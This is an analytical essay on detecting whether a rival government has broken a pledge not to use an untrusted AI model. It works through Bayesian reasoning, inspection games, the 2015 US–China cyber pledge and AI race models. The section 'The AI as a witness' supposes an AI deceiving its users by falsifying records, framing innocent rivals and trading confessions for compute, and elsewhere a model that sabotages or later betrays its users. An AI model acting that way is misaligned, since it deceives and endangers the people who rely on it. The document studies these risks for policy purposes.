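If 20% of operations like this one involve a breach, then 1,000 of them include 200 breaches and 800 innocent operations. The indicator flags 160 of the breaches and 80 of the innocent operations, so 160 of the 240 flagged operations, or 67%, are breaches. If only 2% involve a breach, the indicator flags 16 of the 20 breaches and 98 of the 980 innocent operations, so only 16 of the 114 flagged operations, or 14%, are breaches.

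Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers:

probability of a breach = (p × base rate) / (p × base rate + q × (1 − base rate))

The detection probability, p, is the chance that the indicator flags a real breach, and the false alarm rate, q, is the chance that it flags an innocent case. The arithmetic is easier in odds. A base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The analyst multiplies these odds by p/q, called the *likelihood ratio*, which is 8 for this indicator. This gives odds of 8 to 4, or a 67% probability of a breach.

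The absence of a flag is also evidence. With a base rate of 20%, an operation that the indicator doesn't flag has only a 5% chance of being a breach, because the indicator catches most breaches. If it caught 10% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent cases, the absence of a flag would lower the probability only from 20% to about 18.5%. Covert advice on strategy is closer to this second case.

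Nobody knows the base rate of breaches for pledges like the one between A and B. If frightened analysts in A start from 50%, the same alarm makes a breach 89% likely. A neutral diplomat who starts from 2% would apply Bayes' rule just as correctly and still think B was probably innocent. A's analysts should therefore report the likelihood ratio separately and show the leaders how likely a breach is under several base rates.

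### Fifty operations, one false accusation

An indicator with a false alarm rate of 2% sounds safe, but A will use it more than once. If B carries out 50 independent operations and keeps the pledge in all of them, the chance that the indicator wrongly flags at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If A's government then publishes the flagged operation and doesn't mention the other 49, the case will look much stronger than it is.

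A could require two independent indicators to flag the same operation before it accuses B. If each has a false alarm rate of 2%, both will wrongly flag one operation in 2,500, and the chance of a false accusation over 50 operations falls to about 2%. But A would also miss more breaches. If each indicator catches 80% of breaches, both will flag only 64% of them.

False alarms may also come in clusters. For example, if A misjudges how quickly B's honest programmers work, the indicator could wrongly flag a dozen operations in a month, and A might mistake these false alarms for a campaign of secret AI use.

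### Signs that share a cause

If A finds three independent signs of a breach, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, it can multiply the ratios to get 512. Odds of 1 to 49 then become 512 to 49, and the probability of a breach rises from 2% to 91%.

But suppose the signs are very fast commands, code full of textbook comments, and work that continues through weekends. If B's hackers were using a permitted AI, all three would tend to appear together, so after seeing the first, A would learn little from the other two.

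For each new sign, A has to estimate how much more often it appears in breaches than in innocent cases, among cases that already show the earlier signs. If the first sign is present, and the second appears in 95% of such breaches and 90% of such innocent cases, the second sign's likelihood ratio is about 1.06. It raises the probability of a breach from 14% to about 15%. An analyst who treated the two signs as independent would have reported 57%.

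Reports from human sources can also have a common origin. If a defector and an officer on an intercepted call both come from B's planning office, their agreement about which model B uses shows only what the office believes.

### Planted evidence

Someone who wants A to blame B could plant signs of AI use where A's investigators will look. This could be a third government, C, or an official in A who wants an excuse to use A's own barred model.

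There are precedents in hacking for evidence that points to the wrong culprit. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained clues pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of Chinese hacking by the security company FireEye, lists clues to an attacker's location, such as the language settings in malware and the hours when the operators work. It accepts that attackers could fake these, but says that human error often exposes the deception. This is somewhat reassuring, but FireEye couldn't count the deceptions that worked. An AI that could consistently imitate a group's code and working hours might make fewer of the mistakes that investigators rely on.

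The possibility that someone planted the evidence limits how convincing any sign can be. Suppose a file turns up in 80% of breaches and only 0.1% of innocent cases, a likelihood ratio of 800. If the base rate of breaches is 2%, finding the file raises the probability of a breach to 94%. Now suppose that, if B is innocent, there is a 2% chance that somebody has planted the file. The false alarm rate rises to about 2.1%, the likelihood ratio falls to 38, and the probability of a breach falls to 44%. A better laboratory would not help much, because the file is there and the doubt is about who put it there.

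A should give more weight to evidence that is hard to forge, such as a session log that matches an AI company's own records. Even then, a forger with B's stolen keys can create genuine records of requests that B never made.

### The AI as a witness

An untrusted AI might also have its own reasons to mislead A. This argument is based on what the AI could gain, and it assumes that the AI has aims that outlast its work for B, can predict what A's analysts will believe, and has some way to alter records or contact A.

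On those assumptions, the AI would usually have reason to hide its help, because it could lose its place in B's headquarters if exposed. But it could also gain by making an innocent rival look guilty. If B's model persuaded B that A was cheating, B's leaders would probably rely on the model more. If A's model also persuaded A that B was cheating, both governments would drop the pledge, each thinking the other had broken it first. This could happen without the two models communicating.

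The AI could also offer A a confession, saying that B had used it to plan an attack and asking for protection or more computing power in return. Davidson's argument that one AI could betray others to humans depends on such offers, but Finnveden questioned whether humans could tell which AI was being truthful. If the AI would accuse B whether or not B was guilty, its accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change A's estimate of B's guilt. Asking a second copy of the same model doesn't help either, because both copies have the same training and possibly the same aims.

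A could still use the testimony to decide where to look. If the AI names an account, a payment or a meeting, A can check them against records that the AI could not have altered. A should then base its judgement on those records.

There is little evidence that current models would do any of this on their own initiative, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins it studied. The evidence is better that models' reports are unreliable even when they have no motive to deceive. Claude gave false reports to the GTG-1002 hackers, for example, and agents gave wrong model names to decoys. Anthropic got its first account of the break-ins wrong because it trusted what its models had written, and A would be questioning B's model with much less access than Anthropic had.

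### After detection

Suppose A is fairly sure that its rival is cheating. In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what should happen next and complained that the debate on disarmament was mostly about how to catch violations. He thought that a government would cheat even if it expected to be caught, provided it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), a study for RAND, had already argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

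Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out the responses Iklé considered. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect more important policies. He divided military responses into *restorative* measures, which return the injured country to where it would have been without the agreement, and *punitive* measures, which go further. Restorative measures deter badly. Iklé summed them up as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a cheat who escapes notice wins and one who is caught only returns to the starting point.

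A could take away some of B's advantage by changing the war plans that B's model may have seen and replacing the passwords on its own grid. This is better than the more obvious response, which is for A to start using its own barred model. That would leave B with whatever it had gained in the meantime and create a second danger by letting an untrusted AI into A's headquarters.

Punishing a violation also harms the punisher. Iklé wrote that governments that want to deter violations must be visibly ready for a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and risking a sharper military competition. B may doubt that A is ready to make it. The Belfer Center's *Bilateral Consequences of Compromised Intelligence Operations, 1985-2020* studied 174 exposed operations and found that they damaged relations between the two countries much less than might have been expected. The National Institute for Public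 Policy (2026), an American defence institute that is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically avoids confronting violators to protect the arms control process.

### Choosing a response

How sure A needs to be depends on what it would lose by being wrong. Let G be what A gains by taking a certain step against a guilty B, and L what it loses by taking the same step against an innocent one. The step is worth taking if:

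probability of a breach > L / (L + G)

If a false public accusation would harm A four times as much as a correct one would help, A should be more than 80% sure before making it. If a mistaken private protest would do only a quarter as much harm as a justified one would do good, 20% is enough. With the indicator described above, A would therefore protest privately at 67% and keep watching at 14%. The values of L and G are guesses, but by writing them down, A's ministers could at least see whether they disagree about the evidence or the stakes.

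A private protest lets B explain a misconfigured test or stop without losing face. But B also learns what A has noticed and gets time to wipe its machines. Demanding an inspection carries the same risk. A public accusation can bring in allies, but A's leaders would find it hard to withdraw. Retaliation requires the most confidence, because B might respond to an undeserved attack by starting the war that the pledge was meant to help avoid.

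Waiting can be sensible if A expects better evidence soon. In the meantime, A could leave false documents where B's hackers will find them. Segal and Laskai suggest a similar tactic in *A New Old Threat*, planting fake data on company networks so that thieves can't tell what is useful. But B keeps benefiting from its model while A waits, and Nitze's standard requires detection in time to deny B that benefit.

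### The cost of proving it

A may be unable to show its best evidence. If A plays a recording of B's defence minister discussing the barred model, B will find out how A made the recording, and A will hear nothing about the next breach. When the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith noted that proving the charges in court would be very hard without revealing a good deal about how America spies on the Chinese government.

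If A keeps the recording secret, other governments have to take A's word for what it contains. Iklé thought that evidence of a violation must strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". In the "Yellow Rain" affair, which Roberts describes, the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many of its allies were unconvinced and concluded that America could not keep its evidence straight. Roberts adds that allies sometimes find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing a violation.

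A could use the recording only to decide where to search, then base its public case on what it finds. If the minister mentions a contractor, for example, A might find the contractor's account with an AI company. A could also let a neutral inspectorate hear the recording in private, though every extra listener makes a leak more likely.

### What Obama and Xi promised in 2015

The closest precedent for A's problem is a pledge about hacking between the United States and China. By 2015 the United States had charged the five army officers and was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. China sent a senior official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate before President Xi Jinping's visit that September.

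On September 25, 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. Spying on governments and armies remained acceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* says the two governments also agreed to give timely answers to requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and to hold a high-level dialogue twice a year to review those answers. They could raise complaints there, but neither gained a right to inspect the other's computers. Obama told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and left open the possibility of sanctions, according to the transcript in the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

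### Why the hacking declined

Nine months later the answer seemed to be yes. FireEye had tracked 72 groups suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and had recorded 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them on American networks. The number of active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word. Both articles relied on FireEye's count, so they added little evidence beyond it.

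FireEye was more careful about the cause. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure, and called the pledge "one point amongst dramatic changes".

American pressure may have caused the decline, since the charges against the five officers came in May 2014, just before it began. But Xi was also bringing the army's hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for themselves. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, notes that some of the earlier theft may have been the work of army units moonlighting. If so, an anti-corruption campaign could have reduced the theft even if China had not decided to honour a promise to Washington.

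Segal and Laskai offer a less comforting explanation. Beijing may have been moving commercial spying from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security, in which case "it just intended to stop getting caught". A State Department advisory council thought that FireEye might be missing recent activity or new methods of evasion, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks ‘Ongoing’*. The blog emptywheel pointed out that companies often discover break-ins months or years late, so counts for the latest months could still rise.

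Bayes' rule shows why the decline was only weak evidence that China was complying. Suppose, using invented figures, that FireEye had a 90% chance of seeing such a fall if China was complying and a 60% chance if China had switched to stealthier hackers. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who had thought compliance 50% likely should have raised that only to 60%. A fall in detected breaches is good evidence of compliance only if A has reason to think it would still detect more careful cheating.

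The pledge's wording also made violations hard to identify, because it covered theft carried out "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". FireEye saw hackers interested in navigation technology, which could help an army or a company, and couldn't tell which they meant to help without knowing where the data went. FireEye also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups to the same extent, since some were contractors, patriotic volunteers or criminals.

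### Three years to an accusation

The US government was slow to say that China had broken its promise, and US departments did not say so jointly. In June 2016 a senior official quoted by NDTV said, "We are still doing an assessment." In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking firms including Siemens. In spring 2018 the US Trade Representative, whose office was building a case for tariffs, alleged that China had violated the pledge.

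The State Department did not repeat the charge. That July, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reported that the department was still "closely monitoring" China's conduct. Christopher Painter, formerly its top cyber official, said the trade report did not clearly show a violation. The report's only specific example from after the pledge was the Boyusec case, and Painter wanted to know whether the Chinese state had been behind it. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said most people thought the deal was holding.

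Four months later, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency called China "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he said the agreement had "a marked impact" at first, according to The Washington Times (2018). On December 20, 2018, the Justice Department charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with working for the hacking group APT10 in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The group allegedly broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to enter those firms' networks.

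The deputy attorney general said flatly in a speech that this activity "violates the commitment that China made" (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). The same day, Pompeo and Nielsen (2018) wrote in *Joint Statement*, for the State and Homeland Security departments, that the United States "is concerned that this activity violates" the pledge. They dated the hacking to "at least 2014", so some of it may have predated the pledge. Caixin Global's *U.S. Claim of Broad Spying Campaign Prompts Chinese Rebuke* (2018) reported that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "baseless" and demanded that Washington withdraw the charges.

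The evidence was stronger by then than it had been in the spring, and several other governments said they had been victims too. But it still didn't show whether China had ever complied or, if it had, when it stopped. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have complied for a while, then stopped once American tariffs and investment limits left it with little to gain. The same evidence fits their other explanation, that China never meant to comply.

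People also disagree about whether charging foreign hackers deters them, and Maurer and Hinck (2019) describe the two camps. An article for Brookings argues that, as deterrence, the American indictments look like a "spectacular failure", because media and government reports suggest that China's state-sponsored theft has not meaningfully diminished. Segal and Laskai wanted Washington to accuse China jointly with its allies and to sanction the Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets. A could copy the joint accusation, though allies who had seen only A's evidence would add political weight but no new proof. The sanctions would be harder to copy. A stolen war plan or a piece of AI advice benefits B's government itself, so A would have to punish the government it was trying not to fight.

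## How the chance of detection affects cheating and trust

Before deciding whether to cheat, B's leaders will compare what they could gain by using the barred model with what they would lose if A found out and responded. Writing this comparison as a formula shows how good A's detection has to be, and what else A could change if its detection isn't good enough.

### When keeping the pledge pays

Let G be what B gains by using the barred model undetected, and L what B loses if A judges B guilty and responds. As before, p is the detection probability and q is the false alarm rate. The model may also harm B, for instance by sabotaging B's plans. If h is the probability of such harm and H is the damage it would do, the expected harm is hH.

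If B cheats, it gains G with probability 1 − p, loses L with probability p, and suffers hH on average in either case. If B keeps the pledge, it gains nothing and still loses L with probability q. Keeping the pledge therefore pays if:

(p − q)L + hH ≥ (1 − p)G

Without the hH term, this is a special case of a condition that *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) derives for inspections that can raise false alarms.

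Suppose G and L are both 10, p is 0.6 and the model poses no danger to B. If q is 0.1, the left side is 5 and the right side is 4, so B does better by keeping the pledge. If q is 0.3, the left side falls to 3 and B does better by cheating. Cheating becomes the better choice once the false alarm rate exceeds 20%, because B gains less from honesty the more often A punishes it by mistake.

Avenhaus and Okada allow the loss from a false accusation to be smaller than the loss from a correct one. If B could clear its name after a false accusation and lose only 5, it would again do better by keeping the pledge at q = 0.3, because the left side would be 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. Giving B a way to clear its name when it is innocent therefore helps A as well as B.

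A can raise p by acting on weaker evidence, but this also raises q. Deterrence improves if the rise in p is more than L/(G + L) times the rise in q. When G and L are equal, for example, a ten-point rise in p improves deterrence as long as q rises by less than twenty points. When G is much larger than L, deterrence alone would justify many false alarms, though any of them could start the war that the pledge is meant to prevent. In Avenhaus and Okada's model, the inspector announces in advance its rule for raising an alarm. Under the inspector's best rule, the chance of a false alarm is only as high as it must be to make honesty the other side's better choice.

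### When A cannot punish the winner

With no false alarms and no danger from the model, the condition becomes:

p ≥ G / (G + L)

If faction B would gain as much from an undetected breach as it would lose from being caught, faction A needs to catch half of all breaches to deter it. If the untrusted model could decide the war, B might gain 90 from an undetected breach and lose 10 if caught, so A would need to catch 90%. None of the methods for detecting covert advice comes close to that rate.

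The formula also assumes that detection comes early enough to deny B its gain, as Nitze's standard requires. If A learns the truth only after B has won, B keeps its 90 and loses at most 10, for a net gain of at least 80, even if detection was certain from the start. Once defeated, A may be unable to impose any penalty. L is then zero, and A can deter B only if A is certain to stop every breach before it succeeds.

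*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pledges to pause AI development as a game in which a government can't be punished once it has broken out, meaning that it has advanced without a response from its rival. The paper notes that late detection would hurt the cheat less, so deterrence would need more monitoring. Work on verification often doesn't cover what should follow detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, doesn't specify what response would deter a violation.

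A and B could make some of the penalty independent of who wins. Each could deposit money with a neutral state, which would keep the deposit if inspectors proved a breach. But the deposit would have to be enormous to matter to a government that expected to win a war by cheating.

### The inspection game

In the formula, p is fixed, as though A always searched equally hard. But inspections cost money and strain goodwill, so A would like to skip them when B is honest, and B would like to cheat when A isn't looking. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field that grew out of such arms control problems in the 1960s.

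In a simple version, A decides each month whether to inspect, and B decides whether to cheat without knowing A's choice. An inspection costs A an amount c and finds a breach, if there is one, with probability p. A breach that A misses costs it D. If B cheats in a share x of months, skipping an inspection costs A xD on average, while inspecting costs c + x(1 − p)D. The two are equal when:

x = c / (pD)

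With c = 1, D = 20 and p = 0.8, the breach rate is 1/16, meaning B cheats in 6.25% of months. If B cheated more often, A would inspect every month and B would want to stop. If B cheated less often, A would stop inspecting and B would want to cheat more. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for both to act unpredictably, with B cheating at the 6.25% rate.

B's penalty, L, doesn't appear in the formula for the breach rate, because that rate depends only on what makes A indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. A heavier penalty instead lowers A's inspection rate, which must make B indifferent between cheating and complying and so equals G/(p(G + L)). With G and L both 10, A inspects in 62.5% of months. If A triples the penalty to 30, it inspects in only 31.25%, and B cheats as often as before. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applied this reasoning to criminals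 and the police.

This result holds only if inspecting every month would be enough to deter B. With G = 90 and L = 10, deterring B requires a 90% chance of detection, but an inspection provides only 80%, so B cheats every month whatever A does. Raising L to 30 lowers the required chance to 75%, and B's breach rate drops from 100% to 6.25%. Raising L further does not reduce the breach rate any more.

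*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, objects that the two sides' payoffs are not independent. For example, punishing B would also hurt A. If each punishment lowers A's payoff by 5, catching a breach is worth only 15 to A instead of 20, and the breach rate rises to 1/(0.8 × 15), or about 8.3%. A penalty that hurts A more can therefore lead to more cheating, because A has less reason to look for breaches.

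### Announcing the odds in advance

A can do better by committing to a random inspection schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) builds on work by Michael Maschler in which the inspector announces the chance of an inspection and picks the dates with a "roulette wheel". If A commits to inspecting in just over 62.5% of months, B has nothing to gain by cheating and keeps the pledge. A then loses about 0.63 a month to inspections, compared with an average loss of 1.25 in the game without a commitment.

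A has to keep inspecting a rival that it expects to find innocent, and its finance ministry will probably question the need. A's promise to keep inspecting could be more believable if a neutral inspectorate chose the inspection dates by lot.

The number of inspections matters too. Suppose A may demand one inspection in a crisis that lasts two months, the inspection always finds a breach, and B loses as much when caught as it gains when it gets away. By von Stengel's formula, A should inspect in the first month with a probability of one in three, because B can cheat freely once A has used its inspection. If A commits to these odds, B keeps the pledge until A has used its inspection. A pledge with no fixed limit on inspections would avoid this weakness. A usually wouldn't know whether B had already got away with a breach, but A's best schedule is the same either way.

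A may also have to decide how to divide its inspectors. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* studies the smallest effort that deters all violations by two parties when inspectors can miss some. The whole team should go to one party, chosen at random, if each extra inspector adds more to the chance of detection than the last, and should split between the two if each adds less. A could apply the same rule to B's cyber command and B's general staff.

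A's analysts can also use the game to estimate the base rate of breaches, which they would otherwise have to guess. If breaches occur in 6.25% of months, and an indicator flags 80% of breaches and 10% of innocent cases, then the probability of a breach after an alarm is about 35%. But the 6.25% base rate assumes that B knows A's costs and calculates as rationally as the game requires.

### A pledge that nobody can check

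Many people argue that unverifiable pledges are worthless, and the game in *Agreements Have a Clock* shows why they could be right. Each government either pauses or advances. In an example with invented values, a government gets 60 if both pause, 40 if both advance, 80 if it advances alone, and 10 if it pauses alone. Each government gets more by advancing, whatever its rival does, so both advance and each gets 40 instead of 60. Verification is therefore worth at most 20 to each government.

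An unverifiable pledge could even do harm, because an honest government gives up its model while a dishonest rival keeps using its own. The honest government may also relax its defences because it believes the rival's promise.

If A's evidence is no better than chance, p equals q and the term containing L drops out of the compliance condition. B is then as likely to be penalized if it keeps the pledge as if it breaks it, so threatening a heavier penalty does not deter B from cheating. The only remaining deterrent is the danger from the model itself.

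But even without inspectors, A usually has some chance of discovering a broken pledge through defectors, leaks or AI companies' logs. That chance can be enough to deter B when it has little to gain from cheating. If B would gain 1 from a forbidden use and lose 10 if caught, a chance of about 9% deters it. The objection is strongest for war planning, where B has much more to gain and A's evidence is poorest.

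Under the invented values, a government gains 20 by cheating if its rival is honest and 30 if its rival is cheating too. With L at 10, the detection rate needed to deter B is therefore 67% if B believes A is honest and 75% if B believes A is cheating. A can make B easier to deter by proving that A is keeping its promise.

### Wagman's pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that rivals can restrain each other without trust. Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, thinks neither the U.S. nor China will hold back if it believes the other is secretly advancing. She doesn't expect them to agree on privacy, censorship or military use, but thinks neither would benefit from losing control of an AI that can copy itself or evade oversight. She proposes that they agree on early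 warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both would slow or pause specified work.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance becomes the rational choice. In the formula, this means raising p and L until they outweigh G.

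Small daily chances of detection can add up to the overall chance A needs. Suppose B uses the barred model every day for a month, and A has a 3% chance of noticing each day. The chance that A notices at least once is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%, which is enough to deter B when G and L are equal and there are few false alarms. If B needs the model for only one day, A's chance of noticing is 3%. False alarms also add up over time. If A has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest B each day, the chance of at least one false accusation over the month is 26%, above the 20% limit in the earlier example.

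Imperfect checks should deter long hacking campaigns better than they deter a single request for advice. Wagman's proposal concerns AI development, which takes months and leaves more evidence for a verifier to notice.

Experience offers some support for her view. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on inspection games, observes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. This may be partly because governments tend to sign agreements they already intend to keep. Wagman also chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. *Soft Law, Hard Consequences* (Bello, 2026) examines how the task force influences national laws even though its standards are non-binding and unevenly enforced. However, unlike a country's laws, which are public, B's use of the model would be secret.

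### Restraint through shared danger

A third view is that A and B will avoid untrusted AI even with little checking, because it endangers whoever uses it. If A can detect nothing and makes no false accusations, the condition becomes hH ≥ G. Suppose B thinks the model has a one in ten chance of betraying it (h) and that a betrayal would do 100 units of harm (H). The expected harm is 10, which is enough to offset a gain (G) of 10 without any inspections. B would have this reason to abstain even if it had never signed the pledge.

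Biological weapons are the best precedent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the argument that states have rarely used them, despite a weak treaty, because the user is fairly likely to be infected. The Soviet Union still developed them secretly in closed cities that most maps left out, and one of its laboratories caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Fear of the weapons seems to have discouraged their use more than their development, which is somewhat encouraging for A and B because their pledge is about use.

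The comparison is also weaker because everyone knew that anthrax kills, whereas the evaluators only suspect that the barred model is dangerous. B's leaders will act on how dangerous they think it is, and if they put the chance of betrayal at 2%, the expected harm is only 2. Months of perfect behavior would make them less afraid, even if the model was waiting for a better moment to betray them.

Fear of betrayal is also less likely to restrain B when the prize is larger. If G is 90, B would have to think betrayal 90% likely before fear alone restrained it. A government that is losing the war may also feel that it has little left for the model to destroy, which lowers H just as G is rising. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses when states use technologies before learning to make them safer, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind avoids a risky technology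 unless it catches up. Two governments on the edge of war are probably more hostile than that.

B's fear of the model can still reduce the amount of checking that A needs. With G and L both 10 and no false alarms, an expected harm to B of 4 from using the model lowers the required detection rate from 50% to 30%. If B already thinks the model somewhat dangerous, credible evidence of the danger could deter B as much as better inspections would. A could give B the results from its own evaluators, though B might suspect A of exaggerating them.

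### Whether knowing more about a rival makes a race safer

Verification gives each side information about the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that such information can increase the danger.

In one model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

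The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, capability matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals, capability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to catch up. The winner is likely to be reckless only if both teams are weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. The safest case in both rows is the one where teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but governments can hardly choose not to know their own capability.

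In this game the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Each of two states has a performance level k, its capability minus its safety, and the first state wins with probability:

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52.5% of the time if m is 1, about 65% if m is 6, and over 99% if m is 50.

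In one model of a race, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In the plotted example, private knowledge becomes safer when m, the measure of decisiveness, rises above about 6. If a small lead guarantees little, close rivals have less reason to gamble, and states that discover a wide gap compete less. But finding out that the race is close leads both sides to abandon caution if a small lead decides everything.

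Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples fit this pattern. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country quickly built more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik showed publicly that the rivals were close, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons set off no race because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since the researchers chose one example for each combination of secrecy and gap between rivals.

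Their work also weakens the argument from shared danger. In one version of the game, the risk of disaster depends on the loser's care as well as the winner's. With enmity at 0.9 and neither state knowing its capability, each chooses only 55% as much safety when both states' care counts equally as when only the winner's counts. Each bears all the disadvantages of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. A and B would be in a similar position if both ran untrusted models, since each could suffer from a disaster that the other caused.

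A's and B's inspectors should report only whether the other side has kept the pledge. Learning that B has complied reassures A, but learning that B's hackers are almost as good as its own might push A to use its barred model. The conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between transparency and security is another reason to limit the reports. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) recommends a different kind of openness, in which each side learns what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about those fears. This should keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness, and it needn't reveal who is ahead.

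### Lowering the detection rate that A needs

If A can't improve its detection much, it can try to make less detection sufficient. It could allow B to use trusted AI, reduce what B could win by cheating, or find breaches sooner. To compare these, let K be the gain that B keeps even if A catches it. With no false alarms and no harm from the model, the requirement is:

p ≥ G / (G − K + L)

If K is greater than L, the required p is above 100% and no amount of detection is enough. Suppose G is 90, L is 10, and A usually catches B early enough to limit K to 5. In the table, K shrinks in proportion to G unless detection becomes immediate:

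| Change | G | K | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| A catches breaches immediately | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| The prize is half as large | 45 | 2.5 | 86% |
| Trusted AI provides two-thirds of the gain | 30 | 1.7 | 78% |
| All three | 15 | 0 | 60% |

These numbers are invented, and different starting values could change which improvement is most urgent. For example, if A were slower to catch B, and B kept 20 even when caught, no detection rate would be high enough, and the most urgent improvement would be faster detection.

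An earlier alarm rests on less evidence. Avenhaus and Okada find that when timing doesn't matter, the inspector can wait until the last stage, when it has the most information, to raise an alarm. When later detection is worse for the inspector, they judge an alarm rule by the average time before an honest party sets off a false alarm and the average time before a cheat is detected. A would want the first to be long and the second short. The 2015 hacking pledge fell far short of this, since Washington took three years to say it had been broken.

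A can reduce B's gain from cheating (G) without B's cooperation. It can divide its power grid into sections so that one intrusion can't black out the country, and keep reserves so that one attack can't decide the war. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much defecting first would raise a side's chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 to B and the banned model would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 95%, G is 45. If A's preparations limited that rise to five percentage points, G would be 5. With B's loss if caught (L) at 10, A would then need to catch only a third of breaches to deter B.

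Allowing trusted AI lowers G because B then compares the barred model with a good legal substitute. If B has no trusted model, A could share one. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a similar bargain, in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself. But if A shared a model, B would need to be sure that A had not hidden a backdoor in it, and A would be strengthening an enemy.

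Trusted AI also makes cheating harder to detect, because machine-like behaviour is no longer evidence of a breach. Suppose it reduces G from 90 to 30 but also lowers A's detection rate from 90% to 70%. If A catches breaches immediately and raises no false alarms, the detection rate it needs to deter B falls from 90% to 75%. A met the old requirement exactly, but its new rate of 70% is too low, so B will cheat. A and B could allow trusted AI only on machines that keep records for inspectors. B would then have its legal substitute, and any other AI in its headquarters would be easier to recognise.
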